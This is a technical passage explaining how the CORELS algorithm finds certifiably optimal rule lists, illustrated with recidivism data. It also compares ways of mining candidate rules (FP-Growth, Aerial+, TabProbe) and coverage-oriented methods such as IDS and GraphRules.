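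CORELS finds the best rule list by *branch and bound*, a standard technique for problems with too many possible answers to try them all. It keeps a queue of *prefixes*, the opening rules of possible lists. It takes a prefix from the queue and extends it with each unused candidate rule in turn. For each new prefix, it calculates the score of the list that stops there and a lower bound, a score that no list with those opening rules can beat. If the lower bound is no better than the best score found so far, CORELS drops the prefix, along with every list that starts with it. When the queue is empty, the best list found so far is optimal.

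The basic lower bound relies on the order of a rule list. Since the first matching rule decides each case, adding rules at the end can correct the default rule's mistakes but not those of the opening rules. It can't reduce the penalty for those rules either. The lower bound is therefore the mistakes that the opening rules make on the cases they match, plus λ for each opening rule.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and CORELS has already found the list with the rule about P, which scores 0.25. A list could also open with "Y, so re-arrested", which matches 8 people and is wrong about 3 of them. The lower bound for every list that opens this way is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so none can improve on the best score, and CORELS drops all 61,490 of them at once.

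*One-step lookahead* goes slightly further by including the penalty for at least one more rule, which any longer list must have. For example, "J, so not re-arrested" makes 2 mistakes on the people it matches and has a lower bound of 0.20. That is below 0.25, but extending the list would add at least another 0.10 and raise the bound to 0.30. CORELS has already scored the list that stops after this rule, at 0.35, so it can skip every longer list that starts this way.

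The basic bound eliminates 3 of the 18 possible opening rules, and lookahead eliminates another 11. The other four make no mistakes on the people they match. One of them is "not P and J, so not re-arrested", which is right about all 7 people it matches. Its basic bound is 0.10, and its lookahead bound, which counts one more rule, is 0.20, so neither excludes a list that starts with this rule and scores below 0.25.

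The bound for *identical cases with opposite labels* eliminates these four. Two profiles in the table contain both outcomes, and every rule list makes at least one mistake in each. The rule "not P and J" matches nobody in either profile, so any list that starts with it will make at least 2 mistakes later. These mistakes add 0.10 to the bound, bringing it to 0.30.

The same argument gives a short, easy-to-check proof for this table. Every list makes at least 2 mistakes, which add 0.10 to its score, and two rules add another 0.20. Any list with two or more rules therefore scores at least 0.30. The best list with one rule scores 0.25, so the search can stop.

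CORELS has three further ways to narrow the search:

- **Length cap.** With two classes, a default rule that predicts the more common one is wrong at most half the time. The best score is therefore at most 0.5, and since each rule costs λ, the best list has at most 1/(2λ) rules. This allows 5 rules at λ = 0.1 and 50 at λ = 0.01. The cap falls as the search finds better lists. After a score of 0.25 at λ = 0.1, for example, it is 2.
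- **Minimum support.** Suppose a rule decides less than a share λ of the cases. Deleting it would add at most that share to the error and would save λ, so the list would improve. Every rule in an optimal list must therefore decide at least a share λ of the cases. By a similar argument, it must also get at least that share right.
- **Permutations.** Two prefixes with the same conditions in a different order match the same people overall, so they leave the same people for later rules. CORELS keeps only the order with the fewest mistakes. For example, P followed by J makes 1 mistake on the 15 people the two rules match, and J followed by P makes 2. Any rules added afterwards would do equally well in both cases, so CORELS can drop the second order.

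The minimum support also applies to the candidate pool. CORELS can leave out conditions that match less than a share λ of the cases without changing the best score, so it avoids CBA's difficult choice of threshold. But this is only a rough filter. The rule "Y and not J" in the two-rule list matches three people and gets two right, which is enough to pass for any λ up to 0.10. It still drops out of the best list at 0.05, because the default rule would have got one of those three people right anyway.

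The permutation bound matters more as lists grow, since ten rules can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways. Angelino and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 candidates and up to ten rules, it reduces the maximum number of prefixes from about 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁴. They chose this example because they were aiming at problems of about that size, and they regard ten rules as a rough upper limit for a list people can interpret. The other bounds have to eliminate nearly all of the remaining prefixes.

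*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that, with enough time and memory, CORELS reaches the same best score in whatever order it explores the prefixes, so the order affects only the speed. CORELS usually runs faster when it explores the prefixes with the lowest bounds first. It can also start with a rule list from another program, such as CBA, which gives it a good score to beat.

### The recidivism list

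Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. For the 6,907 people with complete records, they predicted who would face a new criminal charge within two years of their COMPAS assessment. The features were sex, age, number of prior offences and three measures of juvenile crime. The roughly 122 candidates for rules were single conditions and pairs of conditions. The researchers split the data into ten parts and ran CORELS ten times, each time training on about 6,217 people and testing on a different part.

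With λ = 0.005, CORELS most often returned this list:

```
if age 18–20 and male, then yes
else if age 21–22 and 2–3 priors, then yes
else if more than 3 priors, then yes
else no
```

This is the list described near the start, with the second age group corrected. The opening example in Angelino and colleagues' paper gives that group as 21–23, but they divided age into 18–20, 21–22, 23–25, 26–45 and over 45, and the lists in their results use 21–22. *Systems Optimizations for Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists*, by Larus-Stone, Angelino and colleagues, also gives 21–22.

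Seven of the ten training sets produced these three rules, though not always in the same order. The other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with 2 or 3 priors. The three- and four-rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS on the people left out of training. The length of the list depended on λ, as it did for the 20 people. With λ = 0.01, the training sets gave two or three rules, and with λ = 0.02, all ten gave the same single rule, "more than 3 priors, so yes".

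CORELS found the best list in about one second on average, but took much longer to prove that no other list was better. Larus-Stone and colleagues report that a run on a laptop took 36 seconds and examined 28 million lists, at 1.3 microseconds each. Without bounds, a program would take about 9 hours to check every list of up to five rules, and this would prove nothing about longer lists. Checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

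Angelino and colleagues tested which bounds mattered by removing them one at a time, using the Florida data and records of 29,595 people whom New York police had frisked or searched. For the New York records, the task was to predict whether the police would find a weapon. The table shows how many times longer CORELS's search took without each bound.

| Removed from CORELS | Florida, λ = 0.005 | New York, λ = 0.01 |
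| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (average time) | 0.98 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Lowest bound first | 1.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Minimum support | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| One-step lookahead | 13.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Permutations | 8.4 times | over 68 times |
| Identical cases | over 180 times | 3.8 times |

Without the bound for identical cases, CORELS ran for more than two hours on the Florida data and used about 250 GB of memory before the researchers had to stop it. The categories they used allow at most 320 different profiles, so the 6,217 people in a training set include many who look the same but had different outcomes. With the bound, CORELS never had to examine prefixes longer than five rules, although the simple length cap at λ = 0.005 would have allowed 100. This suggests that much of the three-rule list's error comes from people whom no list could tell apart using these features.

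Smaller values of λ allow longer rule lists, which take more time to find and prove optimal. For the New York data, CORELS took 0.6 seconds to find and prove the best list at λ = 0.04, which had two rules. It took 70 seconds at λ = 0.01, for three rules, and about 27 minutes at λ = 0.0025, for lists of six to ten rules.

The number of training cases matters much less. In the laptop tests by Larus-Stone and colleagues, all with λ = 0.01, CORELS took 80 seconds on a larger set of New York police data with 566,839 training cases, but 53 minutes on breast cancer data with only 684. Angelino and colleagues warn that proving optimality can be difficult when the data have many relevant, strongly correlated features, because many different lists then score almost equally well.

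### What the certificate proves

The certificate of optimality proves that no better list exists for the same candidates, training data and λ. If a certified short list performs badly, a better search won't help, so the person building the model has to change the features, the candidates or λ, or accept a different kind of model. CBA and samplers don't provide this certificate, so a bad short list from one of them might be the result of a poor search, and a better program might find a good list of the same length.

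The certificate also provides a standard for judging faster methods. On the 20 people at λ = 0.1, CBA's list scores 0.30 and the certified minimum is 0.25, so CBA has missed a better list.

The proof covers only lists built from the candidates. Angelino and colleagues limited each Florida candidate to two conditions, so CORELS never considered a rule about men aged 21 to 22 with 2 or 3 priors. They also grouped the number of priors into 0, 1, 2 or 3, and more than 3, so no list could use a cut-off above 3. The minimum support bound justifies leaving out rare conditions, but there is no similar proof for leaving out rules with more than two conditions or other cut-offs.

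λ is also the user's choice. On the 20 people, both the one-rule list and the two-rule list are certifiably optimal, one at λ = 0.1 and the other at λ = 0.02. The certificate can't settle which of them a court should use. Nor does the penalty measure everything that makes a list hard to read, since CORELS counts rules and ignores their width. "Age 18–20 and male" costs no more than "more than 3 priors", although the reader has twice as many conditions to check.

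The score counts all mistakes equally. The one-rule list for the 20 people wrongly predicts re-arrest for one person and misses two people who were re-arrested, and each of these three mistakes adds 0.05. Equal weighting is a problem when one class is rare. Police found weapons on only about 5% of the people in the New York data, so a list that always predicts "no weapon" would be wrong about 5% of the time. Angelino and colleagues therefore repeated records from the rarer class until the training sets were roughly balanced. The New York lists are optimal for this adjusted data, in which weapons are far more common than in the original records.

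The certificate applies only to the training data, so it doesn't guarantee how well the list will perform on new people. In the Florida experiments, average accuracy was never more than about one percentage point higher on the training data than on the test data, so the lists didn't overfit much, but this is an experimental result that doesn't follow from the proof. The test cases also came from the same county and years as the training data, so the experiments don't measure how the list would perform elsewhere or later.

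The certificate also doesn't establish causation. If the jobless 19-year-old found work, the two-rule list's prediction would change, but that doesn't show that the job would prevent a re-arrest. Angelino and colleagues state that CORELS models are "predictive only" and unsuitable for making policy, partly because the models don't account for how serious different mistakes are or what it costs to collect the information.

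Other rule lists may score almost as well as the best one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all such lists. An inspector could then check whether any of them uses a less objectionable condition.

If CORELS stops early, it still returns the best complete list it has found. The lowest bound among the remaining prefixes limits how much better any other list could be. If the best score so far is 0.25 and no remaining prefix has a bound below 0.23, that list is at most 0.02 from optimal, which may be good enough. Users can limit the size of the search in advance, and CORELS estimates how much of the search remains.

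### Exact search since CORELS

Later methods have removed some of these restrictions. In their review, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe CORELS as fast for hundreds of thousands of cases but limited to data with few features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. They also describe a 2021 method by Yu and colleagues that minimizes the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. It translates the whole problem into logical formulas and passes them to a general-purpose solver. Because it builds its rules during the search, it doesn't need a pool of rules mined beforehand.

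Most of the recent work concerns decision trees, which test one condition at a time and branch on the result. A rule list is a tree in which one branch of every test leads straight to a prediction, and writing each path of a tree as a rule turns the tree into a list. Many exact methods for trees combine branch and bound with *dynamic programming*, which means solving the problem for a subgroup of cases once and reusing the answer whenever that subgroup recurs. Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (2020), for example, penalizes each extra leaf of a tree much as CORELS penalizes each rule.

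Three methods from 2025 aim to make this kind of search more practical. Vidal and Ferry report that Chaouki and colleagues reorganized the search to save time and memory, and that Brita and colleagues developed a method for numerical features with many possible cut-off points. The second method addresses a weakness of CORELS, whose certificate holds only for the intervals that the user chose in advance. Babbar and colleagues developed SPLIT, which searches exactly for the top of the tree and then completes the lower branches greedily. SPLIT is much faster and its trees are close to optimal, but it cannot certify that the whole tree is optimal.

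*Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) brings different search orders into one framework for trees that predict either classes or numbers. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) points out that methods based on dynamic programming, if interrupted, often return an incomplete or lopsided tree that can be worse than a greedy one. CORELS avoids this problem because adding a default rule to any prefix makes it a complete list.

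Researchers disagree about how much exact search gains in practice. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that greedy methods are often optimal or nearly so when someone computes the true optimum. Both findings can hold, because the gain can vary between datasets and a greedy model can be nearly as accurate but longer than necessary. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* cites evidence from 1995 that greedy trees are larger than optimal ones on average. For someone who has to read the model, the shorter length may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

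## Does a smaller pool of candidate rules give a better classifier?

A smaller pool makes CBA and CORELS run faster, but it doesn't reliably make the classifier shorter or more accurate. Recent methods use neural networks to cut the pool, sometimes to a hundredth of its size or less. In some tests, CORELS became more accurate after this cut. That is surprising, because CORELS is supposed to find the best list its candidates allow. It probably happened because some of the searches stopped early.

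### Why mining produces so many candidates

With *f* yes-or-no features, there are C(*f*, *w*) × 2^*w* different sets of *w* conditions. C(*f*, *w*) counts the ways to choose *w* features, and 2^*w* counts the ways to require a yes or a no for each. The table adds up these counts.

| Most conditions allowed | 30 features | 60 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 34,280 | 280,960 |
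| 4 | 472,760 | 8,083,120 |

Researchers call this growth *rule explosion*. Doubling the number of features multiplies the pool by 4 if rules have at most two conditions, and by 17 if they have at most four. Medical data can have far more features than this. *Discovering Association Rules in High-Dimensional Small Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2025) uses tables of at most 86 samples that record whether each of about 18,000 genes has low, medium or high activity. Such a table has about 1.46 billion possible pairs of conditions.

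The minimum support threshold keeps most of these out of the pool, and lowering it admits more of them. Of the 26 possible sets of conditions, 6 match at least 40% of the 20 people, 16 match at least 25%, and 25 match at least 10%. The number of sets also grows on real data. For a dataset that describes 8,124 mushrooms as edible or poisonous, *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Groth and Degeler, 2025) reports 221 sets at a threshold of 50%, 5,093 at 10% and 23,271 at 1%.

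They mined these sets with FP-Growth, a widely used algorithm that Jiawei Han, Jian Pei and Yiwen Yin introduced in 2000. FP-Growth reads the data only twice, whereas Apriori reads it once for each rule width. On the first pass, FP-Growth counts the single conditions and drops the rare ones. On the second, it sorts each case's remaining conditions from most to least common and stores them in a tree, where cases that begin with the same conditions share a branch. To find the common sets that contain a particular condition, it collects the branches leading to that condition and mines them in the same way.

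Every exhaustive miner returns the same rules for the same thresholds, so a faster miner doesn't shrink the pool. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, the miner HMine took 2 seconds and FP-Growth took 21, and both found 125,223 rules. When Karabulut and colleagues allowed three or four conditions per rule at a minimum support of 5%, the count reached millions on the larger datasets and mining took hours.

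Older methods limit the pool in several ways. A miner can search only the features or classes of interest, as CBA's miner does. It can keep a fixed number of the top-ranked rules on some measure. It can drop a set of conditions if a longer set matches exactly the same cases.

### Pool size and classifier size

The size of the candidate pool affects how much computation is needed, but a person reads only the finished classifier, which can be far smaller. For tic-tac-toe, CBA produced a classifier of 8 rules from a pool of thousands.

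Shrinking the pool can make the classifier either shorter or longer. The 20 people show both effects. Suppose the pool contains only the 6 single conditions, without the 12 pairs:

| Pool | CBA | CORELS, λ = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 single conditions | 1 rule, 3 mistakes | 3 rules, 2 mistakes |
| 6 single conditions and 12 pairs | 2 rules, 2 mistakes | 2 rules, 2 mistakes |

With the small pool, CBA's highest-ranked rule is "P, so re-arrested", and no later rule reduces the errors, so CBA stops there. With the larger pool, CBA produces the two-rule list from its earlier run. CORELS goes the other way. Without pairs it can't use "Y and not J" as one rule, so it needs two rules to say the same thing:

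```
if P, then re-arrested
else if not Y, then not re-arrested
else if J, then not re-arrested
else re-arrested
```

This list scores 0.16, and the two-rule list from the larger pool scores 0.14. Each list has three conditions in total, so the longer one may not be much harder to read.

Recent papers on rule mining usually give the size of the candidate pool under the heading "number of rules". Karabulut and colleagues do this in their tests with CBA and CORELS, and don't report how many rules the finished classifiers had. When they call a rule set concise, or say it has full data coverage (every case satisfies the conditions of at least one rule), they mean the mined rules. The figure of 1,409 for CORELS is therefore the number of candidates it picks from, not the length of its final list.

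### How Aerial+ reads rules off a neural network

Aerial+, the method in the 2025 paper by Karabulut, Groth and Degeler, finds candidate rules with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Aerial+ turns each row of the table into 0s and 1s, with one position for every value of every feature. It then adds random noise between -0.5 and 0.5 and trains the network to recover the original row. The middle of the network is too narrow to copy everything, so the network must rely on regularities, such as two values that usually occur together. For each feature, the network outputs a probability for every possible value, and these add up to 1.

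After training, Aerial+ feeds the network artificial rows and looks at what comes out. In the paper's example, a table records the weather (cold or warm) and a drink (tea, coffee or soda):

1. To test "warm", the program sets warm to 1, cold to 0 and each drink to one third, so the input contains no information about the drink.
2. The network returns a probability of 0.70 for warm and 0.86 for soda.
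3. The value for warm is above the first threshold, 0.5, so "warm" is common enough to use as a condition.
4. The value for soda is above the second threshold, 0.8, so Aerial+ records the rule "if warm, then soda".

Aerial+ does this for single values and then for pairs of values, leaving out any value that failed the first threshold. For CBA, it keeps only rules that predict the class. Candidates for CORELS have no class, so Aerial+ applies only the first kind of check to them.

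PyAerial's *User Guide* describes the two thresholds as counterparts of minimum support and minimum confidence. But the thresholds apply to the network's estimates, which can be wrong, so the software also calculates each rule's actual support and confidence from the data. Users can filter on those values.

The finished classifier is still interpretable when a neural network is used at this stage, because a reader can see every rule and count the cases it matches. It is harder to find out why a rule is missing. With FP-Growth, a set of conditions that isn't in the pool either had too little support or had more conditions than the user allowed. With Aerial+, the network may have failed to detect it. The rules from Aerial+ can also differ slightly between runs unless the user fixes the random seed, so CORELS could return different lists for two runs, each certified as optimal only for its own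 pool.

Aerial+ is most useful for wide tables. In the tests on gene data, FP-Growth was faster below about 30 columns, where training the network took longer than mining. At 150 columns, FP-Growth took about 1,000 seconds to find rules with two conditions, and Aerial+ was 10 to 100 times as fast. But a network needs examples to learn from, and Karabulut and colleagues warn that Aerial+ can find inaccurate rules when a table has few rows.

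### How TabProbe uses a model trained on other tables

TabProbe is an attempt to solve the problem of small tables. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules*, Karabulut, Daza and colleagues (2026) replace the autoencoder with a *tabular foundation model*, a network already trained on a very large number of other tables. Given a new table as context, it predicts a missing column without further training. They tried three such models, TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT. An extended version of the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as "Model-Agnostic Association Rule Learning with Tabular Foundation Models".

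TabProbe queries its model much as Aerial+ does. For example, to test the conditions "takes antivirals" and "has malaise" in data on hepatitis patients, it makes an artificial row with both values set to yes. For each column in the real table, it gives the model the other columns as inputs and that column's values as the correct answers, then has the model predict the column's value in the artificial row. If the predictions make the two conditions plausible enough together and give survival a probability of at least 0.8, TabProbe records the rule "if antivirals and malaise, then survives".

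Predicting one column at a time takes more computation, because a table with 50 columns needs 50 predictions for each artificial row, while an autoencoder needs one. TabProbe was the slowest method compared, although it still finished within a minute on a powerful graphics processor for tables with up to 120 feature values. Its check on the conditions is also weaker than in Aerial+. When the model estimates whether "takes antivirals" is plausible, TabProbe has to hide that column, since otherwise the input would contain the answer.

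The paper's printed formula for confidence mistakenly divides a rule's support by the support of the predicted class instead of the support of the conditions. For "P, so re-arrested" in the table of 20 people, this gives 35% / 45%, or about 78%, instead of 87.5%. The 78% is the share of re-arrested people who had more than 3 priors. The definition in words next to the formula is correct, so the error is probably a misprint.

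### Accuracy with smaller pools

To test Aerial+, Karabulut and colleagues gave CBA and CORELS candidates from either FP-Growth or Aerial+ and measured accuracy on cases left out of training. FP-Growth's minimum support was 1%. These are the results for CORELS, with times that include mining:

| Dataset | Candidates: FP-Growth | Candidates: Aerial+ | Accuracy: FP-Growth | Accuracy: Aerial+ | Seconds: FP-Growth | Seconds: Aerial+ |
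| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes in Congress | 4,553 | 61 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Breast cancer | 2,047 | 369 | 73.7% | 75.8% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Mushroom | 23,271 | 335 | 90.1% | 99.0% | 61 | 2 |
| Chess endgames | 37,104 | 837 | 81.1% | 93.7% | 106 | 3.9 |
| Spambase | 275,003 | 1,409 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1,258 | 5.2 |

The time savings are large and consistent. On Spambase, the wait fell from 21 minutes to 5 seconds. Accuracy never fell, and it rose by 9 percentage points on the mushroom data and 13 on the chess data. CBA's accuracy changed much less. It stayed within one point on four of the datasets and rose from 66.4% to 71.1% on the fifth, breast cancer. That dataset has only 286 patients, so the increase represents about 13 people.

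The comparison of pool sizes isn't quite fair to FP-Growth, however. Karabulut and colleagues describe a limit of two conditions for both methods. Spambase has 155 feature values after its numbers are split into intervals, which allows at most 12,090 sets of one or two conditions. FP-Growth's pool of 275,003 for CORELS must therefore include sets with more than two conditions. So must its CORELS pools on the other four datasets, while all of Aerial+'s would fit within the limit. Some of the reduction may therefore come from using candidates with fewer conditions, which FP-Growth could also have produced. The pools reported for CBA on Spambase, 125,223 and 33,418, are also too large for class rules with at most two conditions.

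The TabProbe tests used five small medical datasets, with 72 to 155 rows each, and the same five larger datasets. The table gives average results for CBA and CORELS.

| Source of candidates | Small: pool | Small: accuracy | Larger: pool | Larger: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN | 657 | 84.5% | 8,719 | 86.5% |
| TabICL | 616 | 82.9% | 8,100 | 86.5% |
| TabDPT | 641 | 82.2% | 4,341 | 85.4% |
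| Aerial+ | 579 | 80.7% | 9,095 | 87.6% |
| FP-Growth, 30% support | 266 | 79.7% | 13,454 | 84.9% |
| FP-Growth, 20% | 422 | 80.0% | 14,882 | 88.1% |
| FP-Growth, 10% | 934 | 83.5% | 19,588 | 87.9% |
| FP-Growth, 5% | 2,066 | 83.1% | 44,424 | 88.1% |
| FP-Growth, 1% | 13,991 | 83.3% | 59,603 | 88.0% |

TabPFN did best on the small datasets, but its lead over FP-Growth at 10% support was less than one percentage point, or about one patient in a hundred. On the larger datasets, FP-Growth was about 1.5 points ahead of the best foundation models. Karabulut and colleagues play this down because FP-Growth had up to ten times as many rules, but it didn't need that many. At 20% support, its accuracy was already 88.1% with a pool only 1.7 times the size of TabPFN's, and quadrupling the pool after that did not improve accuracy.

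FP-Growth's lead seems to come mainly from its results with CBA. The foundation models came within two points of the other methods or beat them on all five larger datasets with CORELS, but on only two with CBA. This may be because CBA has no penalty for length and so can use many narrow rules.

These averages suggest that the choice of candidates matters more than their number. Lowering the support threshold from 30% to 20% added about 1,400 candidates on the larger datasets and raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while lowering it from 5% to 1% added about 15,000 and left accuracy unchanged.

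### Why would more candidates make CORELS less accurate?

If one pool of candidate rules contains another, CORELS can build every list from the larger pool that it can from the smaller. A completed search of the larger pool must therefore find a score at least as good, given the same training data and λ. Yet accuracy on the mushroom data was 99.0% with 335 candidates and 90.1% with 23,271.

One possible explanation is that Aerial+ found useful candidates that FP-Growth had missed. Another set of results in the Aerial+ paper makes this unlikely. Karabulut and colleagues also ran CORELS on FP-Growth's pools at different support thresholds. Any set that matches 40% of the mushrooms also matches 1% of them, so each pool in this table should contain all the pools above it:

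| Minimum support | Mushroom: candidates | Mushroom: accuracy | Chess: candidates | Chess: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 221 | 92.9% | 4,046 | 81.3% |
| 40% | 413 | 99.0% | 5,881 | 94.1% |
| 30% | 823 | 96.6% | 8,434 | 91.0% |
| 20% | 1,811 | 94.6% | | |
| 10% | 5,093 | 92.5% | 19,312 | 93.5% |
| 1% | 23,271 | 90.1% | 37,104 | 81.1% |

In the table, accuracy rises with the first increase in pool size, presumably because the smallest pools lack some useful conditions. On the mushroom data, it then falls with every further increase, even though the larger pools still contain the good candidates.

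A list with a better score can also be less accurate, because CORELS may give up some accuracy for a shorter list. This effect is probably too small to matter here. At λ = 0.01, a one-rule list that gets 10% of the cases wrong scores 0.11. A list that gets 1% wrong scores better as long as it has fewer than ten rules.

Overfitting is a more plausible explanation, because a larger pool of conditions makes it more likely that one fits the training data by luck. But the mushroom experiments had about 7,300 training cases, enough to limit the effect of luck on a short list. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. Applied to every possible list of up to three rules from 23,271 candidates, it implies with 95% probability that training accuracy overstates true accuracy by no more than about 5 points. The observed fall was larger, at 9 points. CBA's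 accuracy on the same data rose with a larger pool, from 95.7% with 65 rules to 99.8% with 27,800. For Spambase, the same calculation allows a gap of about 7 points, so overfitting could explain the whole 1.9-point difference there.

CORELS may instead have stopped before it finished searching. Karabulut and colleagues ran it through imodels, a Python package of interpretable models. In a copy of the code on DagsHub, the default settings are λ = 0.01 and a maximum of 10,000 rule lists, far fewer than the 28 million that CORELS examined for the Florida data.

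Under such a cap, a larger pool leaves less room for lists with more than one rule. With 413 candidates, CORELS can try all 413 one-rule lists and then extend about 23 of them with every possible second rule. It can extend about 11 with 823 candidates, about 4 with 1,811, and only one with 5,093. With 23,271, the one-rule lists alone exceed the cap. The real numbers of extended lists would be somewhat higher, because the bounds would eliminate some lists. Accuracy on the mushroom data also falls as the pool grows. The chess results fit less well, since accuracy recovered to 93.5% with 19,312 candidates before it dropped again.

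The cap is the best explanation for the mushroom results, but this is an inference, because Karabulut and colleagues don't report which limit they used or whether each search finished. They probably changed at least one default, since the package normally also combines its input columns in pairs, and 275,003 columns would have produced 37.8 billion pairs. The long running times don't show whether the cap was responsible, because they include mining.

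The training scores would be a good way to tell an unfinished search from overfitting. If the list from the larger pool had a worse training score than the list from a smaller pool contained in it, the larger search can't have finished. If it had a better training score but did worse on new cases, the cause would be overfitting.

If the cap is responsible, the smaller pools helped by making better use of a limited search, and a longer search might have removed their advantage. A user could guard against this with little extra computation by running CORELS on the small pool first and starting the search of the large pool from that result. Even if the second search stopped early, it would return a list that scores at least as well as the one from the small pool.

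## What happens to cases that no rule covers, or that several rules cover?

If no rule matches a case, most classifiers use a default rule. If several rules match, the classifier needs an order, a ranking or a vote to choose between them. Either way, reading a single rule may not reveal how the classifier reached its prediction. Researchers have therefore tried to find rules that cover more cases and overlap less.

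### Three meanings of full coverage

"Full coverage" can mean that every case gets a prediction. Any classifier with a default rule achieves this, even if it has no other rules. More strictly, it can mean that every case matches at least one written rule that predicts a class (100% explicit coverage). Papers on rule mining, including those on Aerial+ and TabProbe, use the phrase when every row of a table matches some mined rule, whatever feature that rule predicts. In the 20-person table, for example, "if P, then not Y" holds for 5 of the 8 people with more than 3 priors, and "if not P, then not Y" holds for 7 of the other 12. Together these rules match everyone, but neither predicts re-arrest.

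Even when explicit coverage is 100% on the data, a new case may have a combination of features that no written rule matches. Siala and colleagues give an exact test for this, which uses a program called a SAT solver to search for a possible case that matches no written rule. The default rule can apply only if such a case exists. The search uses background knowledge to exclude impossible cases, such as a person who is both under 21 and over 45. The 20-person table has three yes-or-no features, so a reader can check all eight possible profiles by hand.

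### How Interpretable Decision Sets reward coverage

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) treats coverage as part of what makes a model readable. Its method, IDS, selects unordered rules, which may predict different classes, from a mined pool. It scores a rule set with a weighted sum of seven terms. Two terms raise the score for cases that at least one rule classifies correctly and for classes that have at least one rule. The other five penalize the number of rules, the number of conditions, wrong matches, and two kinds of overlap.

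Take these four rules for the 20 people:

```
if P, then re-arrested
if Y and not J, then re-arrested
if not P and not Y, then not re-arrested
if not P and J, then not re-arrested
```

The top two rules come from the original two-rule list and the bottom two from CBA's list. The next table compares the top two rules with all four, with every term given a weight of 1.

| Term | Top two rules | All four rules |
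| --- | --- | --- |
| People whom a rule classifies correctly | +9 | +18 |
| Classes with at least one rule | +1 | +2 |
| Rules | −2 | −4 |
| Conditions | −3 | −7 |
| Overlap between rules for the same class | −2 | −7 |
| Overlap between rules for different classes | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong matches | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

The shorter set scores one point higher. If the weight on correct coverage doubles, the four-rule set scores higher, 18 to 10. With a default of "not re-arrested" for the shorter set, both sets make the same 20 predictions, so the weights affect only how many of those predictions come from a written rule.

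None of the seven terms in the IDS objective measures the default rule's mistakes. Each wrong match lowers the score by a point, but leaving the same case to the default rule doesn't lower it, whatever class the default assigns. The objective therefore somewhat favors leaving hard cases uncovered.

Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with this partly through tuning. They chose the seven weights using 5% of the data, and accepted only weights that gave at most 15 rules and left at most 15% of cases uncovered. On the records of 150,743 patients with one of six diseases, IDS produced 12 rules and left 13% of patients uncovered. CBA produced 32 rules and left 14% uncovered. Letham and colleagues' Bayesian method produced 11 rules and left 18% uncovered, and had no rule for two rare blood cancers. Across the three datasets in the paper, the default or the tie-breaking method decided 14% to 22% of cases.

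The limits used in tuning may have increased coverage more than the objective did. When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the reward for correct coverage, the uncovered share rose only from 13% to 14%. The IDS search is guaranteed to reach, on average, about two fifths of the best possible score, but this guarantee is weak because IDS subtracts each penalty from a large constant to keep every term positive. For the 20 people and 18 sets of conditions, with equal weights, these constants add up to 13,374, and the rewards can add at most 22. A set with no rules would therefore reach over 99% of the best score.

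*PyIDS* (Filip and Kliegr, 2019) describes a faster version of the program and two practical difficulties with the original. The seven terms have different scales, so a user can't easily tell how a weight will affect coverage or length. The search is also partly random, so repeated runs can return quite different rule sets.

### A method that maximizes coverage

In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) made coverage the objective of their GraphRules method, which tries to match as many training cases as possible with at least one rule. The other requirements became limits that the user sets: a minimum accuracy (called confidence above) and a maximum width for each rule, a maximum number of rules, and a maximum overlap between any two rules. The overlap limit applies even if both rules predict the same class.

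GraphRules starts from a pool of candidates and works greedily:

1. It drops every candidate that is too inaccurate or too wide.
2. It draws a graph with one point for each remaining rule. An arrow runs from rule A to rule B if too large a share of the cases that match A also match B.
3. It selects the rule that matches the most cases, then deletes that rule from the graph along with every rule whose arrow points to it.
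4. It repeats step 3 until it reaches the maximum number of rules or the graph is empty.

Suppose the limits for the 20 people are at most two conditions per rule, at most four rules, at most 50% overlap and at least 85% accuracy. Six rules qualify. GraphRules selects "P, so re-arrested", which matches 8 people, and deletes two narrower rules about P. The three remaining rules match 7 people each. If it then selects "not P and not Y, so not re-arrested", it deletes the other two because they overlap too much with that rule. The two selected rules cover 15 of the 20 people and leave out the 5 people under 21 with 3 priors or fewer.

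With a minimum accuracy of 80%, the rule "not P, so not re-arrested" also qualifies, because it is right for 10 of the 12 people it matches. GraphRules selects it first and "P, so re-arrested" second. Together these rules cover everyone, so explicit coverage rises from 75% in the earlier run to 100%. But if the default in the earlier run is "not re-arrested", all 20 predictions are the same in both runs.

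GraphRules also has a guarantee, which weakens as the candidates overlap more. For seven rules, the guaranteed coverage is at least 66% of the best possible if no candidates overlap. If the overlap limit is 50% and every selected rule has at least two arrows pointing to it, that figure falls to about 22%, so the experiments are better evidence than the guarantee.

Antony and colleagues used ten public datasets and two on Alzheimer's disease. They took 160 to 1,530 candidate rules per dataset from the branches of decision trees and gave the same candidates to GraphRules and IDS. The table shows averages over the 12 datasets, with coverage and accuracy measured on test cases.

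| Method | Explicit coverage | Accuracy | Rules | Conditions in widest rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRules | 97% | 0.85 | 7 | 4 |
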